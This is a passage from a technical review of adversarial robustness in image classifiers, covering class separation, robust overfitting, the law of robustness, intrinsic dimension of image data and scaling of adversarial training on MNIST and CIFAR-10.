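| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. All the distances are more than twice the radius, as a robust classifier requires. For MNIST, this is true even at the larger radius of 0.3 that many other studies use.

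Separation between classes guarantees that a smooth and perfectly robust classifier exists, so Yang and colleagues concluded that the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods rather than from the task itself.

The measurement covers only the images in these collections, but the theorem applies only if all images that could occur are separated. The test is also easy to pass, since two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by 0.2 in at least one pixel. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation, but reply that any close pairs with different labels must be too rare to show up in the test sets, and so should hardly affect robust accuracy there.

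To show that real networks could represent such classifiers, they trained standard architectures on the test images as well as the training images. Robust accuracy on the test images, measured with a standard attack, rose to 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Without the test images, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 93% robust accuracy on the training images but only 44% on the test images.

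Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorization. They combined it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the output within the perturbation radius. On SVHN, in one setting, robust accuracy on the test images rose from 54% to 62%, and the gap between training and test images shrank from 33 points to 8. On CIFAR-10, with a stronger penalty, robust accuracy rose from 49% to 52% and the gap shrank from 43 points to 26. But most of the narrowing on CIFAR-10 came from a drop in robust accuracy on the training images, from 91% to 79%. With plain adversarial training, dropout narrowed the CIFAR-10 gap by six points without improving robust accuracy on the test images. Discouraging memorization is evidently not enough to make a network learn a robust rule.

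### Networks that fit robustly but do not generalize robustly

Prach and Lampert tested the same position with networks whose robustness they could guarantee. Every layer of these networks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the gap between the two highest scores gives a safe radius around each input. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly with a safe radius larger than $\varepsilon$. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. They usually set $\varepsilon$ to $36/255$, or about 0.14, in the $\ell_2$ norm.

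They first asked whether the networks were too small to fit the data robustly. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes, with a loss function that rewards large margins and without the random crops and flips that normally make memorization harder. Both networks fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected one had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on them even at radius 1, about seven times the usual radius. Both networks did much worse on new images at every radius.

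The architecture was another possible cause, since Lipschitz networks lack several components that help ordinary networks generalize. To test this, Prach and Lampert built one network that they could train for either accuracy or robustness by changing a single number in the loss function. With one setting, it reached 93.2% accuracy on new images but had no certified robustness. With another, it reached 61.7% certified robust accuracy and 76.8% ordinary accuracy. The architecture can thus generalize well and fit robustly, but no setting they tried did both.

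The amount of training data made the largest difference. In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five points. Accuracy depended on data in the same way on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, except that more data made little difference when accuracy was near chance or near 100%. Longer training on the same images helped much less, and its benefit tapered off.

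One proposed explanation for the steady gain per doubling of the training set is that a classifier's prediction for a given image may depend mostly on a few similar training images. The $n$th training image has a probability of order $1/n$ of being among those few. Summing these probabilities gives a logarithm, which grows by a constant amount with each doubling.

At five points per doubling, going from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images to about a million would raise certified robust accuracy from 62% to about 84%. Prach and Lampert tried this with images from a generative model. Robust accuracy rose at first, but the gains eventually diminished for Lipschitz networks of fixed size. The best result they cite, from a carefully designed system that also used a million generated images, is 78.1%. The shortfall may be due to the quality of the generated images or to a fixed-size network running out of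 capacity as the data grows.

### Directions too small for a robust classifier

Prach and Lampert tried to explain why robust classifiers need more data by looking for features that an adversary can erase. They split the 3,072 pixel dimensions of CIFAR-10 into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then removed some components and trained new networks on the rest.

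| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network: accuracy on new images | Lipschitz network: certified robust accuracy on training images | Lipschitz network: certified robust accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

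Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network given only these components is right 85% of the time. The last 1,024 components contain 0.02% of the variance and still allow 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A robust network cannot use any of these components, even on the training images, because the adversary's changes are too large compared with the differences between images.

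The bottom row is closest to a task for which Prach and Lampert proved that robust learning is infeasible. The task resembles Li and colleagues' grid task, with $d-1$ random signs as the grid position and a tiny last coordinate that reveals the label, but Prach and Lampert count training examples instead of parameters. With $d=23$ there are about 4.2 million patterns of signs, so 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Once the adversary has erased the last coordinate, a learner can only guess on the other patterns, and its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. A table of all 4.2 million labels would be perfectly robust and take no more storage than 131,072 weights of 32 bits each, so data rather than capacity limits the learner at this size.

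On CIFAR-10, however, the low-variance directions account for little of the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. With only the first 512 components, an ordinary network still reaches 91% and a robust one stays at 61%, so the gap is 30 points, compared with 32 with all components. The bottom row resembles the theorem's task mainly because Prach and Lampert removed components 17 to 512, which a robust classifier needs most.

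### Training past the best point

Continued adversarial training can also make a robust network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked adversarial loss on test images throughout training. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$, the loss fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then rose to 51.4% while the loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with radius $4/255$, the test loss rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They call this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, continuing after a network has fitted its training data usually does no harm.

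Stopping training early avoids the damage, and 1,000 images held back from training are enough to find a good stopping point. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the 43.4% adversarial loss reported for TRADES, a method that had looked like a clear improvement. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could account for nearly all the recent progress attributed to new algorithms.

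They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, where early stopping gave an adversarial loss of 46.9%. Penalties on large weights, blanked-out image patches and blended images all gave worse results at the end of training, and none did much better than early stopping alone even when combined with it. The only clear improvement came from more data. Adding 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier, together with early stopping, lowered adversarial loss to 40.2%.

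A close fit to the training set is not always harmful. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that there are networks with almost no adversarial training error that also have low adversarial loss on new inputs. Their result requires well-separated classes, data of sufficient quality and a limited perturbation radius. The network size needed depends on how smooth the target function is. They did not prove that training finds such networks.

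### The cost of fitting noisy values

For predicting numbers instead of labels, Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, determined how much a close fit to noisy data costs. The data are $Y_i=f^*(X_i)+\xi_i$, where $f^*$ is an unknown smooth function on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, the inputs are spread over the whole cube, and $\xi_i$ is noise. A prediction rule $\hat f$ must come within $\delta$ of every training value. Its adversarial error is the average over new inputs $X$ of

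$$\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\big(\hat f(X')-f^*(X)\big)^2 .$$

For the best such rule and the least favorable $f^*$, this error is of the order

$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}+\int\mathbb E\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx,$$

where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of $f^*$ and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term arises because $f^*$ itself varies within the adversary's reach, and the second is the usual error of learning from $n$ examples. The third is the price of fitting noise. If $\hat f$ reproduces a noisy value at $X_i$, an adversary who starts within $\varepsilon$ of $X_i$ can move the input there, and will choose the training point with the largest noise.

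Suppose $\hat f$ exactly fits 100 training points on the interval from 0 to 1, and the radius is 0.05. About ten training points then lie within that radius of a typical new input, and for Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the largest squared noise among them averages about $3.8\sigma^2$. With 1,000 training points, about 100 lie within the radius, and this average rises to about $7.7\sigma^2$. More data thus makes an exact fit less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". In one of their simulations, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 raised the adversarial error of an exact-fitting method from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error of a method that smooths over the noise fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

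If $\delta$ is at least a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, the extra error is negligible. If $\delta$ stays bounded as $n$ grows, the error no longer shrinks to zero once the radius reaches about $n^{-1/d}$. This holds for every architecture and any number of parameters, so using a larger network does not help. Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between passes 30 and 1,000 over the data, its ordinary error rose by 14%, while its adversarial error at radius 0.1 more than doubled.

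Peng and Yang suggest that this helps explain why deep networks are fragile, but the mechanism fits photographs poorly. For 50,000 examples, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.00002 in one dimension, 0.34 in ten and 0.996 in 3,072. By Yang and colleagues' measurements, every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.22 from any training image with another label, and the adversary can move the test image only 0.031, so it never reaches a training image with a conflicting label. Fitting wrong labels can therefore cause fragility on such images only if it also distorts the classifier away from the mislabelled images.

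### What a robust fit to the training set proves

Defenders of the capacity explanation reply that fitting a training set robustly is much easier than generalizing robustly. In response to Yang and colleagues, Li and colleagues point out that separation does not ensure that a network of moderate size can represent the robust classifier. About $Nd$ parameters can robustly fit $N$ training points of dimension $d$, but robust generalization can take exponentially many in the worst case.

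The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on test images are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. They had to label balls around 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, and Li and colleagues' construction can do that with roughly 184 million parameters, whatever the images show. Prach and Lampert acknowledge the same limit in their own experiment. They write that their networks have enough capacity for the current amount of data, but not necessarily for the whole distribution, and they expect larger models to help once training sets are much larger.

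Adversarially trained networks are more robust on their training images than on test images, which is roughly what we would expect if they were too small to represent a robust rule. Li and Li argue that such a network would settle for an accurate but fragile rule and memorize the balls around its training images. In a related account of ordinary training, *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) attributes low robustness to networks fitting simple features first and neglecting more complex robust ones. But the gap between training and test images doesn't by itself favor network size as the explanation, since it also appears in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task, where a linear classifier is robust.

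Robust overfitting is harder to attribute to limited capacity. Rice and colleagues' network was eight points more robust halfway through training than at the end, with the same number of parameters and the same data, so its size did not prevent the better result. Yet stopping early still leaves an adversarial loss of 43%, and network size may contribute to that loss.

The gain from each doubling of the data also supports the data explanation, at least up to 50,000 images. A network with too little capacity would have difficulty fitting additional images robustly, but these networks fit them all. However, a shortage of data alone does not explain why Rice and colleagues' wider networks were more robust with the same training images, or why Prach and Lampert's gains diminished at a fixed network size.

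Training a network of fixed size on more and more real images would help to show whether data or capacity limits robust accuracy. If only data is lacking, robust accuracy should stay near 100% on the training images and keep rising toward that level on new images. If capacity is lacking, robust accuracy on the training images should start to fall and should meet robust accuracy on new images well below 100%.

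## Whether real tasks meet the assumptions of the theorems

Another way to approach the dispute is to ask whether photographs have the properties the theorems assume. The law of robustness assumes labels with random errors and inputs with many dimensions. Its other conditions, on the distribution of inputs and the size of weights, matter less because later work has weakened them. The law limits a function's slope, which is only indirectly related to robust accuracy. The tasks of Nakkiran, Garg and colleagues, and Li and colleagues need a cue that is easy to detect and easy to erase, and a harder rule that remains when the cue is gone.

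### How much noise real labels contain

Without noise, the law gives no bound. With noise, a model that fits every label exactly has $\varepsilon=\sigma^2$, so the bound on its slope $L$ becomes $\sigma\sqrt{nd/p}$, and the number of parameters must satisfy

$$p\gtrsim\frac{\sigma^2\,nd}{L^2}.$$

If the labels are $\pm1$ and a small random share $e$ of them is wrong, $\sigma^2$ is about $4e$. At a slope of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the law therefore requires about $4d$ parameters for each wrong label and none for correct labels. This fits the construction that places a bump, described by $d$ coordinates, at each mislabeled point.

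Some image datasets contain very few wrong labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses a version of CIFAR-10 with two classes, animals and vehicles. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, misclassifies 0.05% of the test images. The best possible classifier should do at least as well, so the noise level should be at most about 0.002. For 50,000 training images, the law then requires about $100d$ parameters, compared with $50{,}000d$ if the labels were coin flips.

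The noise level also depends on how people produced the labels. CIFAR-10's creators searched the internet for each class name, shrank the images, and then had people remove mislabeled ones. For a later set of labels, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people classified each shrunken test image without knowing the search term. Their disagreements imply a lowest possible error that is higher than the transformer's error on the original labels. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) points out that even defining the lowest possible error is a problem for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because many of their images fit several labels.

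Bubeck and Sellke tentatively propose reading $\sigma^2$ more broadly, as the difficult part of the task. They would measure it by the ordinary test error of reasonably good models, which they put at a couple of percent for MNIST. A model with training error below that would then count as fitting below the noise level, even if every label is correct.

This makes the law's condition easy to meet, but the resulting noise level depends on which models count as good. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists a best test accuracy of 99.84% for MNIST, which would make the noise 0.16% instead of a couple of percent. A better model would lower the noise further, even though the images would be the same.

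A more serious difficulty is that the proof relies on random noise, which a model can fit only by memorizing. But the label of a difficult image follows from what the image shows, so a function that captures the rule relating images to labels can label it correctly without memorizing. The broader reading therefore works only if no small, smooth function captures that rule, which is most of what the argument was supposed to show. Bubeck and Sellke call this whole discussion highly speculative.

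### Noise that training itself creates

Adversarial training may add label noise to a correctly labeled dataset, because it perturbs each image but keeps the original label, and the perturbation may make the image more ambiguous. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, proved a lower bound on the resulting share of wrong labels. The bound grows with the perturbation radius and the ambiguity of the original images, and it is trivial if every original label is certain.

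They also perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images adversarially, once, and then trained a network on them normally. The network clearly overfitted when the radius was 16/255, but not when it was trained on the original images or on images with much larger random noise. One would expect this if the adversary's changes, unlike random ones, had made some labels wrong. But 16/255 is twice the usual radius for CIFAR-10, and people can still recognize images changed by 8/255, so there may be much less label noise in practice. The law also assumes that examples are independent and drawn before training, whereas adversarial training computes new ones from the current model throughout training.

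Fitting wrong labels harms robustness in experiments. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) reproduces results in which adding random label errors to MNIST and CIFAR-10 steeply raises adversarial loss. The paper's own theorem holds for every input distribution and guarantees an adversarial loss of at least 25% for any classifier that fits all its training labels, once there are enough examples that a large share of inputs lie near a wrongly labelled one. If images could fill the whole space of MNIST pixel values, this would take more than $10^{500}$ examples at radius 0.2. The effect seen with 50,000 examples must therefore depend on how real networks classify inputs that lie between training examples, or on special structure in the data.

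Paleka and Sanyal also found that human labelers' mistakes do less damage than the same number of random mistakes. Real label noise thus seems rarer and less harmful than the noise the theorems assume.

### Stopping at the noise level

To support their suggestion that training could stop at the noise level, Bubeck and Sellke cite the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues. Those experiments include changes measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, which the law uses:

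| Dataset | $\ell_2$ radius | Lowest adversarial loss during training | Adversarial loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| ImageNet | 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Stopping early helps, but Rice and colleagues looked for the point with the lowest adversarial loss, without using a noise level to find it. Each row also compares two points in the training of the same large network. To show that early stopping removes the need for a large network, one would have to stop a small network early and find it as robust as a large one.

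With enough data, early stopping matters much less. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without 20 million generated images. Early stopping picked a point after fewer than 90 of 400 passes through the data when the generated images were left out, but when they were included, the network was best at the end of training. Perhaps a network cannot memorize the peculiarities of so many images, so it never gets far below the noise level and the law never applies to it.

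### How many dimensions images have

The law's requirement is proportional to the dimension $d$. If images lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of pixel values, the relevant number may be the surface's own dimension, which is the number of independent directions along it. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this effective dimension in place of $d$. They can prove it for surfaces with enough sphere-like curvature, but nobody knows whether images lie on such a surface.

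Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension from distances between images. On a surface of dimension $m$, the number of data points within a small distance $T$ of a given point grows like $T^m$. If doubling the distance takes in eight times as many points, the dimension is 3. Let $T_j$ be the distance from an image to its $j$th nearest neighbor. The estimate from $k$ neighbors is

$$\hat m_k=\left[\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1},$$

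which Pope and colleagues then combine over many images:

| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Estimate from 3 neighbors | Estimate from 20 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

Bubeck and Sellke take slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet from this work.

Pope and colleagues checked the method on dog pictures from a generative model, which they restricted so that the pictures could vary in only ten ways, and the estimates were near 10. They also found that networks needed more examples to tell two dog breeds apart when the pictures varied in more ways, but that enlarging the pictures hardly changed the number needed. So the effective dimension seems to matter more for learning than the number of pixels.

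The method does worse when the true dimension is high. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022), Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues applied it to artificial images that varied in exactly 100 ways and got estimates between 34 and 40. Their alternative uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. If one moves an image slightly off the surface, the model's correction points almost straight back. The corrections from many such moves together cover all the directions that leave the surface, and the number of remaining directions is the surface's dimension. On the artificial images, the alternative gave estimates of 98 and 100. On MNIST, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

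Other methods mostly agree with the lower figures. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports eight estimates for the digit 1. Seven lie between 8 and 15, and the eighth is 85. The method that produced the 85 also gives 26 for a set of face images that most researchers believe to have three dimensions. But agreement among the other seven is weak evidence if they share a tendency to underestimate. For images, the estimates from a later method based on diffusion models, described in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024), depend strongly on the network's architecture. The published values for MNIST differ by a factor of more than ten, and so does any parameter count derived from them.

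For the two-class version of CIFAR-10, the law requires about 307,000 parameters if every pixel value counts as a dimension, and about 2,600 if the dimension is 26. Both figures are small next to networks with tens of millions of parameters. If the labels are that clean, the law explains little about why such networks are fragile.

### Why the scale of the surface matters

A low dimension does not always make the requirement small. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere of dimension $d$ with radius $r$ below 1. A function with slope $L$ varies over this sphere only as much as a function with slope $rL$ varies over a sphere of radius 1. In the isoperimetry condition, $L^2$ becomes $r^2L^2$, and the probability of a deviation of $t$ is at most

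$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\,r^2L^2}\Big).$$

The small sphere thus behaves like one of radius 1 with dimension $d/r^2$. If images of one kind form a 12-dimensional cluster of radius 0.1, the law applies as if the cluster had radius 1 and 1,200 dimensions. This is because inputs with different labels are closer together in a small cluster, so a function that fits them all has to be steeper.

Nearest-neighbor estimates cannot detect this effect because their formula uses only ratios of distances, so shrinking every distance tenfold leaves the estimate unchanged. Bubeck and Sellke expect the scale of the clusters to matter for real datasets. Even an exact value for the dimension would not determine what the law requires unless that scale were also measured.

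### Smooth models that fail on new inputs

If the noise and the dimension are large enough for the law to apply, it limits how smooth a small model can be, whereas practitioners measure robust accuracy on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a model with high robust accuracy should have a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant, and they call the relation among the three quantities a "fantastic open problem". Most image experiments also use $\ell_\infty$ changes, while the law concerns $\ell_2$, though Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds for $\ell_\infty$.

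More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the problem for squared error. Let $\rho$ be the perturbation radius, and let the robust loss at an example be the largest squared error that the adversary can cause there. A change of length $\rho$ moves the output of a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ by at most $L\rho$. If the ordinary training loss is $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$, the robust training loss is therefore at most

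$$\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2 .$$

On new data, no model can have an expected loss below $\sigma^2$, with or without an adversary. The gap between robust loss on new data and on the training set is then at least

$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2=\varepsilon-2L\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}-L^2\rho^2 .$$

Suppose the noise level is 0.10, which corresponds to about 2.6% wrong labels, and a model fits every label exactly, so that $\varepsilon$ is also 0.10. If $L\rho=0.1$, the robust training loss is at most 0.01 while the robust loss on new data is at least 0.10, a gap of at least 0.09. Smoothness alone therefore does not guarantee good robust performance on new inputs, even when the model is almost perfect under attack on its training set.

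At this noise level, however, a very good classifier can still satisfy the result. The floor of 0.10 comes from wrong labels in the new data, and the best possible predictor has the same loss. The guaranteed gap grows as the model gets smoother, because a smoother model has a lower robust loss on the training set. The inequality detects overfitting, but a classifier can overfit in this sense and still identify the true class of nearly every attacked input.

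When labels are coin flips, a sum of bumps can fit them with a slope of 2, and the gap is at least 0.99 at a radius of 0.05, but no classifier can predict the label of a new input better than chance. To be robust on a new input, a model needs a gentle slope and must also classify that input correctly by a wide margin.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the slope of models that overfit. These bounds depend on the number of examples, the dimension and, in one version, the perturbation radius, but not on the number of parameters. The law relates a network's size to its slope, and their inequality relates slope to a gap in loss, but together they do not imply that a small network must have low robust accuracy.

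### Easy cues and hard rules

The constructed tasks avoid this difficulty because their theorems bound adversarial loss directly. Images seem to contain the fragile cues that these tasks rely on, since ordinary classifiers can use directions of tiny magnitude that an adversary easily overwhelms. It is much less clear whether the rule behind the cues is hard to compute or to learn.

The converse theorem of Degwekar and colleagues bears on rules that are hard to learn. Suppose that some classifier for a two-class task is right on at least 90% of inputs whatever the adversary does. Suppose also that there is one fast adversary against which no classifier from a fast training procedure is right more than 60% of the time. Then one-way functions exist. The proof looks at the two classes after this adversary has perturbed them:

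1. The robust classifier can still tell the perturbed classes apart, so they are very different distributions.
2. No fast algorithm can tell them apart from examples, since such an algorithm would itself be a learned classifier that beats the adversary.
3. From any two distributions that one can sample quickly, and that differ greatly but look alike to every fast algorithm, cryptographers know how to build a one-way function.

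Some tasks of this kind would come close to public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender would draw an example from the corresponding class and perturb it, and the receiver would decrypt it with the robust classifier. The sender must also be able to produce new examples, and someone must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier, which may be impossible for a naturally occurring task.

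Degwekar and colleagues doubt that a natural task such as image classification would produce cryptography, but their argument rests on plausibility. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so obtaining them from such a task would be unexpected but not contradictory. The theorem's premise is also extreme, because it requires every learned classifier to do little better than guessing. Adversarially trained networks correctly classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images, while guessing among the ten classes would get 10% right. The theorem does not cover a task on which fast training reaches 57% but cannot reach 90%.

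The converse also does not cover tasks with no small robust classifier, such as the one Degwekar and colleagues build from a hard function $g$. They present the result for tasks with a fast robust classifier. A slow one would also work, because the proof uses the classifier only to show that the perturbed classes differ. But the proof also needs a fast way to generate labeled examples, which the task built from $g$ lacks.

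Photographs might be different, since the scene and the camera produce them without a long computation. If one can generate labeled photographs quickly, the same proof would apply to them even if no fast robust classifier existed, and a robust classifier that had to be exponentially large would be as surprising as one that nobody can learn. But "fast" here includes any polynomial running time, so the converse has no bearing on whether the smallest robust network is a thousand times as large as the smallest accurate one.

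### What human vision can and cannot establish

Degwekar and colleagues take the robustness of human vision as a sign that natural tasks have efficient robust classifiers, at least if one allows some errors. Humans are robust partly because researchers choose perturbation radii at which the changes are hard to see. Even so, human robustness shows that the correct answer stays the same under the adversary's changes, which is strong evidence that robust classifiers exist.

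Human vision is also evidence that the most extreme lower bounds don't apply to classifying photographs. Li and colleagues' theorem shows that, for some tasks with inputs the size of small color photographs, a robust classifier needs more than $10^{600}$ parameters at a radius of 8/255. If people are robust at that radius, classifying photographs cannot be one of those tasks, because the brain has far fewer connections than that.

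Human robustness does not show that a robust classifier can be small. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and far more connections, whereas many networks in robustness experiments have tens of millions of parameters. Nobody knows how much of the brain robust recognition needs, or how to convert connections into parameters. People also learn from years of continuous visual experience, so their robustness fits equally well with the view that networks mainly lack data.

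## What adversarial training shows about model size

If robust classifiers have to be larger than accurate ones, small networks should fail at adversarial training even when they can learn the ordinary task. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found this with MNIST's handwritten digits in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and Bubeck and Sellke later compared the result with their law. Researchers have since trained much larger networks on far more images, and their results suggest that size plays a smaller and less clear role.

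### Small networks that give up

Mądry and colleagues' procedure attacks every training image before the network learns from it. The attack starts at a random point within the perturbation radius and takes small steps that raise the network's loss $\ell$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^t),y)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the radius whenever a step leaves it. Training then adjusts the network's weights to classify the final image correctly. For MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. Training against a single large step takes less computation, but at this radius it produced networks that resisted that attack but had no robustness against the 40-step one.

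The smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled all three numbers, increasing the parameter count from about 14,000 to 52,000, 207,000, 820,000 and finally 3.3 million. Small networks learned the digits well in ordinary training but gave the same answer for every image after adversarial training. According to Bubeck and Sellke, robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at three million.

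The exact percentages depend on the attack. A network of the largest size was 93.2% accurate against one run of the 40-step attack, but 89.3% accurate against a 100-step attack with 20 random starts.

Mądry and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of capacity, since a robust decision boundary may have to be more complex than one that only separates the original images. But a network with too little capacity for high robust accuracy should still be able to do better than chance. A network that always gives the same answer is right on about one image in ten, and one that could robustly recognize even a single digit class would be right more often and have a lower loss. Lack of capacity would explain the collapse only if no network with 52,000 parameters could do even that.

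Small networks with well over 10% robust accuracy probably exist, because rounding MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels undoes most changes of up to 0.3 and takes only a few extra parameters. Adversarial training failed to find these networks. Garg and colleagues' theorem describes a similar case, where a small robust model exists but fast training needs a larger one.

### Predictions from the law of robustness

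Bubeck and Sellke compared the MNIST results with $nd$, the number of parameters that their law requires for a smooth fit to noisy labels. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, $nd$ is roughly one to ten million. They call the comparison highly speculative, but note that this range is much closer to the observed sizes than the classical rule of one parameter per training example.

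That is true of the three million parameters at which robust accuracy reaches 95%, but not of the jump. The jump happens at about 200,000 parameters, which is roughly three times the number of examples and less than a quarter of the lowest value of $nd$. The law doesn't predict a jump either, since the lowest slope it allows falls only gradually as the number of parameters grows.

The prediction also leaves out the noise level. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the law requires $\sigma^2nd$ parameters at a slope of 1, which is roughly 70,000 to 700,000. That range includes the jump. But because the dimension, the noise and the slope can all be chosen so freely, agreement to within a factor of ten is weak evidence for the law.

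For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that a good robust network needs at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The robust networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$, so they raised the possibility that ImageNet lacked a good robust network only because nobody had trained one large enough. Their prediction assumes an effective dimension of about 2,000, a hundredth of the roughly 200,000 pixel values per image, but they also cite an estimate of about 40. It also assumes 14 million training images, the size of the full collection, but researchers mostly train robust networks on ImageNet-1K, a subset of about 1.28 million images.

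| Training images | Effective dimension | $nd$ |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| 1.28 million | 2,000 | 2.6 billion |
| 1.28 million | 40 | 51 million |

Depending on the row, the robust networks of 2021 were far too small or already large enough.

### Size and data on CIFAR-10

Many later experiments found that adversarial training makes larger networks more robust than smaller ones. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites Xie and Yuille, who found gains from depth, and Huang and colleagues, who found gains from width. Separating the effect of model size from that of data requires varying both. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

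They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, a common image architecture, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Generative models supplied between 5 million and 100 million training images, and with rare exceptions each network saw each image only once. The following formula fitted the loss on attacked test images well:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ are higher when the generated images are less realistic.

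Neither the term with $N$ nor the term with $D$ is negligible, so the networks lack both capacity and data. For a given amount of computation $C$, the loss is lowest when $N$ grows in proportion to $C^{0.48}$ and $D$ in proportion to $C^{0.52}$. With ten times the computation, the best choice is therefore a network three times as large and 3.3 times as many images. These exponents also imply that the two terms are almost equal at the best choice.

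When the generated images are poor, adding more of them helps little, so the best use of extra computation shifts toward model size. With the least realistic generator, the exponents were 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data. Robustness on CIFAR-10 takes a great deal of computation, but with good images, the best way to divide it between size and data is close to what earlier work found for language models in ordinary training.

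Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to find a network that was more robust than the previous record holder but used the same amount of computation. The record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Following the formula, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on correspondingly more images, and it reached 71.59%.

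Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy after training on 500 million samples, about 300 million of them distinct. It has about 365 million parameters, judging by shallower networks of the same width, or roughly one per distinct image. For 300 million images with an effective dimension of 26, $nd$ is about eight billion. The network has far fewer parameters than this, but that doesn't contradict the law of robustness, because a network trained on each image only once or twice has little opportunity to fit noise.

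The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than $10^{21}$ for their best network. Based on their exponent for size, a network trained with that much compute would have several trillion parameters. These estimates extrapolate a fit by almost nine orders of magnitude, so they are at best a rough guide. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had already concluded from a smaller set of experiments that more compute alone is not enough.

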